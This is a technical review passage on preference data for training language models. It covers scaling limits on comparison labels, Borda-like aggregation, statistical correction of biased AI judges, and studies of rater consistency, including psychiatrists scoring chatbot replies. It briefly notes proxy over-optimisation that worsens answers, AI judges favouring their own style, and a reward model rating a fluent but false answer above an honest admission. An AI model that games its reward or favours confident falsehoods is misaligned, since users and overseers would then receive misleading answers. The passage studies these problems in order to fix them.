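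M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so picking one of those yields only an average reward. At best, the policy picks the relevant answer with the highest reward, which on average is no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. The logarithm appears because very high values are rare in a bell curve, so a much larger sample has only a slightly higher maximum.

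Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to these limits. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of relevant answers from the ranking, no larger than the KL budget allows, and picks the highest-ranked one. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Random label errors do not change the form of the law, because the developer can rank answers by their share of wins, and the errors average out over each answer's many opponents.

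Suppose K is large enough not to matter and p is 1. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises log M by half, from 9.2 to 13.8, and multiplies the gain by the square root of 1.5, an increase of about 22%. At a constant price per label, the added labels cost 99 times as much as the first 10,000. The return is better where existing data cover little of what users ask. With p at 0.001, the same increase in data raises the upper limit by about 58%.

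The law also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). In the theory, exceeding this budget brings no benefit but does no harm, because the proxy makes the best possible use of its data. Real proxies use their data less well, so exceeding the budget can lead to over-optimisation and make the answers worse.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The result held when random errors reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was looser.

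This is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted about as well as one based on √log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment does not separate the value of more labels from that of more varied prompts. The labels came from a model, and the team selected among existing answers instead of training a policy.

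The theory assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about a third, but a real reward model may learn from a few hundred examples that invented citations are bad and apply this to answers it has never seen. The theory also assumes that labels contain no systematic bias. If raters consistently overrate confident answers, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million will make the reward model reproduce that bias more precisely.

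### What one score leaves out

All these results assume that each answer has one true reward. When people want different things, a single score is a compromise that nobody may actually want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

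In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from wealthy families. The customers say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% find the information a small nuisance, which lowers their benefit by 1 point, and that the other 20% gain 10 points from it. Including the information would benefit students by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

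A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can therefore always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons do give the correct ranking if hidden context acts like ordinary noise that affects every answer in the same way. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because the low-income students differ from the others on one particular kind of answer.

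They also identify the voting rule that standard training follows. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first. The ranking depends on which answers the developer includes, and collecting more labels on the same answers will not remove that dependence.

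The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

One response is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on human comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model, which could not distinguish the two kinds of label, scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving. A model that estimated a range and used its low end as the score did so for 13%, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The range can also indicate unrecorded disagreement between raters.

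Sometimes no set of scores can fit the data. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, a pattern used in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). Each person is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a two-to-one win only if the winner's score is log 2 higher. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A would then add up to 3 log 2, but for any three fixed scores they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More labels would give a more exact estimate of the true figure, 67%, but would not improve the scores.

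Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as if they were the same, and a more detailed internal representation of the answers reduces it. The second comes from preferences that no single score can fit, and a more detailed representation can increase it by revealing circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They measured both parts on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, and the total was often lowest at a medium level of detail. In principle, though, a detailed representation can reproduce any scores that a coarser version of it allows, so the lowest achievable total should not rise with detail. The increases they saw are probably partly due to how they fitted the scores. Their finding of circular preferences is firmer, since these would remain even with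 perfect fitting.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

An AI judge's bias does not make its labels useless, because a developer can measure the bias and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 comparisons and picks model A in 58% of them. People then label a random sample of 400. On those 400, the judge picks A 57% of the time and people pick A 52% of the time, so the judge favours A by about 5 points. Subtracting this from 58% gives a corrected estimate of 53%. In general,

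corrected estimate = AI average on all items − average of (AI label − human label) on the shared items

Machine-learning researchers call the use of human labels to correct an AI judge's estimate prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. If people label a random sample, the corrected estimate has no systematic error relative to human choices, however biased the judge is.

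The correction still has random error because it is estimated from a small sample. When there are far more AI labels than human ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately the variance of the difference between the two labels, divided by the number of human labels. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the difference is 0 when the judge and the person agree, and 1 or −1 when they disagree. The average squared difference is therefore the disagreement rate, so the variance of the difference cannot be larger than that rate.

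If human choices split evenly, a human label has a variance of 0.25. At 75% agreement, the difference also has a variance of up to 0.25, so the simple correction may not reduce the number of human labels needed. At 90% agreement, the variance is at most 0.10, so 400 human labels with the correction give an estimate at least as precise as 1,000 without it.

A refined version multiplies the AI labels by a weight λ, which is near 1 for a judge that tracks human choices well and near 0 for a poor one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula and shows that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ and that, with a suitable λ, its variance is no higher than that of human labels alone. At the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between AI and human labels. The table gives the variance per human label, assuming that AI labels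 are unlimited and that both the judge and the people split their choices evenly.

| Agreement between judge and people | Human labels alone | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

On real preference data, the savings in human labels have been small. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that, on a human preference benchmark with 100 human labels, the simple correction had more than three times the mean squared error of human labels alone, and the tuned version saved about 3% of the labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also reports only a marginal benefit from tuning, because the AI's preferences were only weakly correlated with people's. A method that predicted which comparisons the AI would judge as people do, and used that prediction,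 worked clearly better.

The correction also helps least when developers test new models that may be better than the judge, which is where they need it most. Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge agrees with the true marks 90% of the time. The true marks have a variance of only 0.09, because most of them are the same, while the difference between the judge's marks and the true ones can have a variance of 0.10. Agreement of 90% saved more than half the labels in the earlier example, but here the simple correction may save none. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction of yes-or-no marks can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when one of the best models judged much weaker ones.

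Applying a single correction to all the data can also bias comparisons between groups if the judge's error differs between them. Suppose a judge overrates a new model's answers by 6 points and the old model's by 1 point. Subtracting the same average error from both leaves the new model's lead 5 points too large. Mozer shows that the size of the human sample has no effect on this bias. To remove it, the developer needs enough human labels for each model to measure the judge's error on that model separately. The same applies to languages, subjects and groups of users, so covering more of them requires more human labels, even when the judge can label everything.

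Some researchers instead try to remove a known bias, for example by adjusting an LLM judge's verdicts for answer length. This can backfire, because people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports a correlation of 0.79 between length and human quality scores on a set of machine-written summaries, where adjusting for length made the judge worse at finding the best ones. Researchers therefore need human judgements to tell whether a preference for length is a bias.

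### Correcting the training itself

Estimating a win rate means getting one number right. Training is harder, because the policy can exploit errors on any answer it is able to write. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea of subtraction to the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Their main method, DB-DPO, is a version of DPO that uses

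corrected loss = average loss on AI labels − weighted average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The second average covers the pairs that people have labelled, for which the developer also collects AI labels. It gives more weight to pairs that resemble the ones only the AI judge labelled, because the human-labelled answers may come from a different model.

Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Let N be the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, ν the rate at which the two disagree, and v a measure of how complex the policy is. Under their stronger set of conditions, the shortfall is at most proportional to

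√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

Adding AI labels shrinks only the first term. Halving the judge's disagreement with people shrinks the second term as much as doubling the number of human labels does. The third term disappears if the developer knows exactly how both sets of answers were produced. Otherwise, it can remain no matter how many labels there are.

The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes human choices, that human labels are independent and accurate, and that the policy is flexible enough to represent the true reward. It also assumes that every possible answer has at least some minimum probability under the starting model, and the bound grows as that minimum shrinks. A language model can write so many different texts that the minimum would be tiny. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what reduces the error than for predicting its size.

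Their other method, DIPO, directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, without using the Bradley-Terry formula. Xia and colleagues prove that a version of this estimate is as precise as any regular method can be when there are far more AI labels than human ones. But the result applies only to evaluating a fixed policy, not to training one, and it requires the judge's predictions to converge on people's true preferences, which excludes a judge with a lasting bias.

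Their experiments used AI judges deliberately biased towards the first answer listed, longer answers, or answers the judge itself would probably have written. The target labels came from a gold reward model in the film-review task and from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the other two, not from people. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat a fixed set of alternatives, according to the source of the target labels.

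| Task and bias of the AI judge | Ordinary DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, longer answer | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, judge's own style | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO closed about half the gap to fully clean labels in the film-review task and about a third in the others. The dialogue result is uncertain because each figure there has a margin of error of about 2 points, and that margin doesn't include variation between training runs. When a different model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the summaries and dialogues, DB-DPO still beat ordinary DPO, by about 2 points in each.

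DIPO was less consistent and did slightly worse than its uncorrected counterpart on summaries when GPT-6 Luna was the judge. A variant called DIPO+, which gives extra weight to the target labels, did much better. But its default setting also halves the effective strength of the KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from letting the policy move further from the reference policy.

Xia and colleagues also varied the share of summaries with target labels. DB-DPO with 10% target labels won 73.4% of comparisons when Claude Haiku was the evaluator, while ordinary DPO with 30% won 72.5%. The two were about equal when GPT-6 Luna was the evaluator. In this setting, correcting the AI judge with a small set of trusted labels worked about as well as mixing in three times as many without a correction.

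## Studies that measure how consistent human raters are

The formulas in the previous section depend on how often raters make mistakes and how many of those mistakes they share. Researchers can rarely observe either directly, but they can measure how often two raters choose the same answer and how often one rater gives the same verdict when asked again.

### Agreement in the founding datasets

Three of the projects that established RLHF for language models reported agreement rates, but each compared different groups of people. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues on InstructGPT's answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 160,000 comparisons from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and chose between two replies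 at each turn. In one task, the workers asked for help and chose the better reply, and in the other they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one.

| Task | People compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Hired raters and researchers | 77% | 87% |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers with one another | 73% | 84% |
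| Assistant answers (Ouyang and colleagues) | Hired raters with one another | 73% | 84% |
| Dialogue (Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | 75% |

The gap between 77% and 63% partly reflects how the teams managed their raters. Anthropic chose its raters by how well they wrote and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Unlike the other two teams, it did not train them closely or select them for agreement. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

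The 63% figure is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, because it comes from about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But near-ties are unlikely to explain the low rate, because the dataset left out every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest preference rating available.

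### What 63% agreement implies

The last column of the table assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that each person finds it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 63%, p is about 0.75, which means that about a quarter of the labels are wrong.

A perfect reward model would score only about 75% on a test that uses these labels, because it would disagree with every wrong one. A reward model that is right 90% of the time would score about 70%, so a ten-point improvement in its real accuracy would raise its score by only about five points. A score above 75% would mean that the model had learned to predict some of the raters' mistakes.

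Relaxing the assumptions usually lowers the estimate for the crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right only about 66% of the time. The estimate also falls if some comparisons are harder than others. For example, if everyone knew the answer to 26% of the comparisons and guessed on the rest, agreement would still be 63%, but each person would be right only 63% of the time. Shared mistakes would lower the estimate too.

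Labels with low agreement can still be useful, because training on many comparisons averages out much of the noise. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons prepared by Anthropic researchers, and it picked the researchers' preferred answer 86% of the time. Another project reported an average human score of 75% on the same set.

### Estimates of mislabelling in the Anthropic data

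Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, later tried to find the wrong labels in Anthropic's dataset. They took eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark and counted how many agreed with each human label. For about 26% of the labels, at most three of the models agreed with the human choice. This share was 39% in the harmlessness data and 21% in the helpfulness data. For 7% of the labels, none of the models agreed.

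Some of those labels are plainly wrong. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the reply marked as better suggested asking the dog what it needed, while the other suggested a dog bed and toys.

To find out what caused the other conflicts, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 comparisons and explain their choices. Unlike the original crowdworkers, these people could also answer that both replies were good or that both were bad. Plain mistakes accounted for 64% of the cases where all three people and all eight reward models rejected the original label, but only 2% of the cases where the three people disagreed among themselves. Most of their other disagreements arose because they applied different criteria, had different standards for a helpful answer, or were judging a matter of taste, such as what to do in San Diego.

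The harmlessness data also included pairs in which neither reply was acceptable. In one conversation, a user planning to rob a neighbour asked whether to go late at night. Both replies helped with the plan, and the dataset records one as the winner. The three people often agreed that both replies in a pair were bad, but the two-way choice did not allow that answer from a crowdworker or a reward model. The 26% therefore includes these pairs as well as mistakes and differences of taste.

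*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher estimate for the Anthropic data. The researchers used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's predictions suggest a different one. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the Anthropic labels but only 3.6% of those in HelpSteer, another dataset with human ratings. It flagged 6.1% in UltraFeedback, where a language model supplied the ratings.

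These figures do not show that Anthropic's raters were eleven times as careless as HelpSteer's. Pan and colleagues studied reward models that judge one answer at a time. HelpSteer suits this approach because its raters scored each answer separately, but Anthropic's raters compared pairs. Pan and colleagues do not explain how they converted the pairs. They list 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that they labeled each winner good and each loser bad. An excellent reply that lost to a slightly better one would then count as bad, and the less harmful of two burglary tips would count as good. A classifier could flag both labels as errors even if the rater had chosen correctly.

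The two methods also make different assumptions. The committee's estimate assumes that the reward models are right when most of them contradict a person, but reward models trained on similar data may share biases. Cleanlab's estimate assumes that correct labels are predictable from the text, so it can miss a bias that raters apply consistently. If every rater preferred longer answers, a classifier would learn the pattern and flag few of the resulting errors.

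The committee's 26% estimate is close to the error rate of about 25% implied by 63% agreement. The match is weak confirmation because both estimates assume that one of the two replies was better, and the relabelling shows that often neither was.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Comparing two people's answers does not show whether either person has a stable opinion, so researchers also ask the same person twice. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on six decades of survey research to argue that many recorded preferences do not reflect real ones, especially on questions of value. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Later researchers concluded that people without an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri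 and colleagues suggest that raters do the same when a task requires them to score something they have no view on.

Other raters form a preference while answering, so their choice depends on what the question brings to mind. For example, people respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. Such answers still contain some information about what a person cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks answer A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They object to treating all variation this way, because some of it comes from wording or order effects, which a model should not learn, and some comes from people with no preference at all.

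Raters can also have firm preferences but interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. If so, the remedy is a clearer question rather than a model that caters to each group. Ghafouri and colleagues argue from research on questionnaires that this can happen, but they did not measure how common it is among raters.

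They propose four tests of consistency.

| Test | What the rater judges | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item on another occasion | No real opinion |
| Wording | The same request in different words | A preference formed on the spot |
| Order | The same two answers in reverse order | Haste or carelessness |
| Related items | Several items that involve the same value | No settled position on that value |

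None of these tests can detect whether raters interpret "helpful" differently from one another, because a rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will pass them all. To find such differences, researchers have to interview raters or check whether particular items work differently for different groups.

#### The same item twice

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They counted a contradiction when someone scored two nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. In their main table, they report contradictions in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In an appendix, they use the same similarity threshold but report 24,138 of 43,933, or 55%, and they don't reconcile the two figures. The higher figure fits better with their finding that the typical rater contradicted themselves on 56% of such pairs.

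The team then examined 44 contradictions in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. They attributed 25 to the rater having no opinion. For example, one person greeted a chatbot with "Hello", received a friendly offer of help, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A rater could see that reply as balanced one day and evasive the next. In four cases the rater had probably misread the task, and in one the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

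The scores show that people were inconsistent, but the explanations are the researchers' interpretations. They based the categories partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 contradictions about greetings and thanks under "no opinion". A rater may also have scored a greeting lower after seeing a warmer one. Because the team selected only contradictions, the 25 of 44 cases labelled "no opinion" do not show what share of all ratings lack an opinion behind them.

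#### The same request in different words

For the second test, the team used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings of a pair differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

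These differences show inconsistency only to the extent that the paired requests were equivalent, which a single researcher judged for every pair. In one pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, only the first version specified "without exploiting them", which could reasonably affect a harm rating. That pair produced large differences 22% of the time, compared with 5% for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. There were only three pairs, so the overall rate depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

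#### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. This suggests that inconsistent ratings are not just random noise around the right answer, since removing such noise would make the average more precise without moving it in any particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If that holds up, a developer who keeps every rater gets a more permissive safety standard than one who filters, without anyone having decided that it should be.

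The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, so keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters. In the appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, but 11 also changed when they were drawn only from the less consistent half, so some of the changes may come from using small panels or different people. The paper does not show how the 18.6% relates to these counts.

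The link between consistency and strictness may partly reflect how the team measured consistency. For each rater, they compared the spread of ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread across random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 95 looks more consistent than someone who carefully separates requests for safety advice from requests for instructions.

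Inconsistent raters would also be hard to screen out in advance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the consistency measure, and consistency varied more between themes than between people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

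Experts should have more settled opinions than crowdworkers, at least within their own field. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems and collected replies from four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm.

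Agreement was poor on every quality. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, so real differences between the replies explained less than a third of the variation in scores. Psychologists often treat 0.40 as the minimum for fair reliability. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56, still below the usual threshold for good reliability.

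The psychiatrists disagreed substantially about every type of risk. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was widest on suicide and self-harm, although in their table it was very slightly wider for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Scores for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts deviated from the psychiatrists' average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. This difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

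The lowest ICC was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the replies a 2. Expert A spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5, and when A gave a 4, C almost always gave a 2. In an interview afterwards, C explained that to get a high score, a reply had to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. C reasoned that a chatbot has no information about how isolated a user is or what help they can get. For A, it was enough that a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

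The interviews showed similar differences on the other qualities. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that could not. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat. Expert C looked for attention to the user's culture and stage of life. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from different but defensible approaches to psychiatry, and that more calibration would not remove it.

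The pattern of scores supports part of this conclusion, since random mistakes would not lead one psychiatrist to give the same low score to 332 of 360 replies. But the psychiatrists were interviewed after rating the replies, so they may have constructed reasons for scores they had given more intuitively. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once. The study therefore cannot show how often they would have given the same reply a different score the second time, and some of the remaining disagreement may be noise.

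The low ICCs also don't necessarily mean that the raters' comparisons would be unreliable. The team used a version of the ICC that counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but if A always gave one point more than C, they would still pick the same winner from every pair. The ICC also falls when the replies are similar in quality, because there is less real variation to detect. However, the raters differed in more than strictness. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, while C's were almost unrelated, so B and C would sometimes choose different winners.

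Some of the disagreement may be easier to resolve than Jafari and colleagues suggest. Experts A and C would probably agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, but they disagree on whether it should. A rubric could ask raters only the factual question and leave the other to whoever sets the standard for the product. Judgements about whether a reply to a suicidal user is too directive seem harder to split up this way, because psychiatrists may also disagree about the reply's likely effects and, as Expert B said, there is no objective test for a good response.

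The study had three raters, so it cannot separate the effect of an approach to psychiatry from the effect of the person who holds it, or estimate how common each approach is. All three trained in the United States, and they judged single replies to invented users. Jafari and colleagues present their results as proof that such disagreement can occur, not as an estimate for experts in general. Mental health may also be an unusually hard case, because tax advisers or programmers can check more of their judgements against a rule or a test.

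### Averaging, filtering and keeping disagreement

Averaging works well when raters share a standard and disagree because of random mistakes, but it works badly for the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries. The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, a score that follows neither standard. Averaging also settles policy questions, such as how often a chatbot should remind users that it is not a professional, without anyone having decided them.

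Filtering removes labels that look wrong. Yeh and colleagues cleaned the Anthropic data automatically, using what they had learned about the sources of conflict, and trained a model on the result. GPT-4 judged this model better than or tied with one trained on the original data in 77% of comparisons. However, GPT-4 may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward models that identified the suspect labels. Pan and colleagues instead had the reward model ignore the share of labels least consistent with those of similar answers. They tested this by deliberately reversing some labels in other datasets, which showed that the method can handle artificial errors but not that it can distinguish a mistake from an unpopular opinion.

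Discarding replies that raters disagree on can also remove the cases that most need human judgement. If a developer discarded the replies on which the three psychiatrists disagreed most, more of the discarded replies would concern suicide than ADHD. The remaining labels would be more consistent but would give the model less guidance on the most dangerous conversations.

#### Weighting labels by reliability

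A less drastic option is to keep the labels but give some of them more influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps. The first is to estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. An algorithm estimates the true preference for each pair from the votes, then measures how often each rater matches those estimates. It uses these match rates to improve the estimates and repeats the process until both stabilize.

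One reliable rater can then outweigh two unreliable ones. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are now 9 to 2.25, a probability of 80%, even though B won the vote. The full method also allows for ties and for raters who tend to make particular kinds of error.

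The second step gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If p is the reliability-weighted share of votes for A, and H is the entropy of the split, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero, and λ controls how sharply the weight responds to agreement. With five equally reliable raters and a λ of 1, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51. Ordinary DPO would treat both results the same. An evenly split pair still gets a weight of 0.5, unless the first step marked it as a tie, in which case the method drops it.

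Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with several human labels per pair, using models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Most gains were modest. With DPO on one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Simply dropping the labels in which raters expressed the least confidence raised the larger model's win rate to 45.2%, about half the gain. The largest improvements came with a training method that had performed very badly on the noisier dataset. Even with those improvements, the 8-billion-parameter model won fewer comparisons on another benchmark than it had before any preference training.

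The method found many more ties than a simple vote did, raising their share from 12% to 29% on one dataset. This fits with what Yeh and colleagues found when they let people mark both replies as good or both as bad. Raters who can only choose one reply or the other must pick a winner for many pairs that do not have one.

Reliability weighting assumes that each pair has one true preference, and it measures reliability largely by how closely a rater's choices match everyone else's. If ten psychiatrists shared A's standard and one shared C's, the algorithm would rate the eleventh as unreliable, however carefully that person had worked. The method is therefore better for finding careless raters than for settling differences of value.

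#### Recording who disagrees and why

Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping expert disagreement in the dataset instead of averaging the scores. Experts would state their approach before they begin, and scores would be recorded by approach. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for a general-purpose assistant, because it is unclear whether the next user is curious or in danger. The team also suggests that when experts strongly disagree, a system should be more cautious or bring in a human reviewer.

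Keeping every disagreement can also cause problems, because a personalised reward model for the rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would fit noise. Before treating a difference as one of values, developers need evidence that each person would give the same answer again. Averaging or discarding labels makes sense when people contradict themselves. If their answers are stable but differ from other people's, developers can use interviews or clearer questions to find out whether they understand the task differently or want different things.

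The first of these checks is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items between the two showings so that raters do not rely on memory of their first answers. Interviews and reworded items cost more, so developers may want to reserve them for topics such as self-harm, where the choice of standard matters most.

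### When raters agree on the wrong answer

High agreement between raters does not show that their judgments are accurate. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred replies with links that did not work. If nobody clicks the links, two workers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Asking the same workers again probably won't expose the error, since each is likely to make the same choice.

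The reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on these choices had a related weakness. In one test, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One reply was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The researchers had marked the honest reply as better, but the reward model scored the fluent one much higher. Its three most confident mistakes on that test set were all of this kind. Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote these replies, while the reward model was trained only on text written by models, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the failure.

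Raters can also agree more without producing better labels. Jafari and colleagues kept their calibration session short partly because experts who talk for long enough may converge on a common view, and their scores would then measure conformity. Agreement will also rise if a developer hires only people who already agree with its researchers, or if raters secretly consult the same chatbot.

The psychiatrists scored the replies without known answers or later outcomes, either of which would expose errors the raters shared. As Expert A noted, reassurance that feels supportive now might delay treatment for years.

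## Experiments that train reward models on more preference data

The most direct way to find out what extra labels are worth is to train the same reward model on more and more preference data and see how well it predicts choices it has not seen. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 with Anthropic's comparisons. Each reward model went through the data once, so its accuracy partway through training shows roughly what a smaller dataset would have achieved. For the helpfulness data, they found that

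accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons.

They don't give the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper they equate (log 10)/400 with about 1/174, which is true only of the natural logarithm. If the logarithm is natural here too, doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.015 × 0.69, or about 1.0 percentage point, and a tenfold increase adds about 3.5 points. Doubling the size of the reward model adds about half a point. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite a similar gain for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries of 1.1 points per doubling, up to about 65,000 comparisons.

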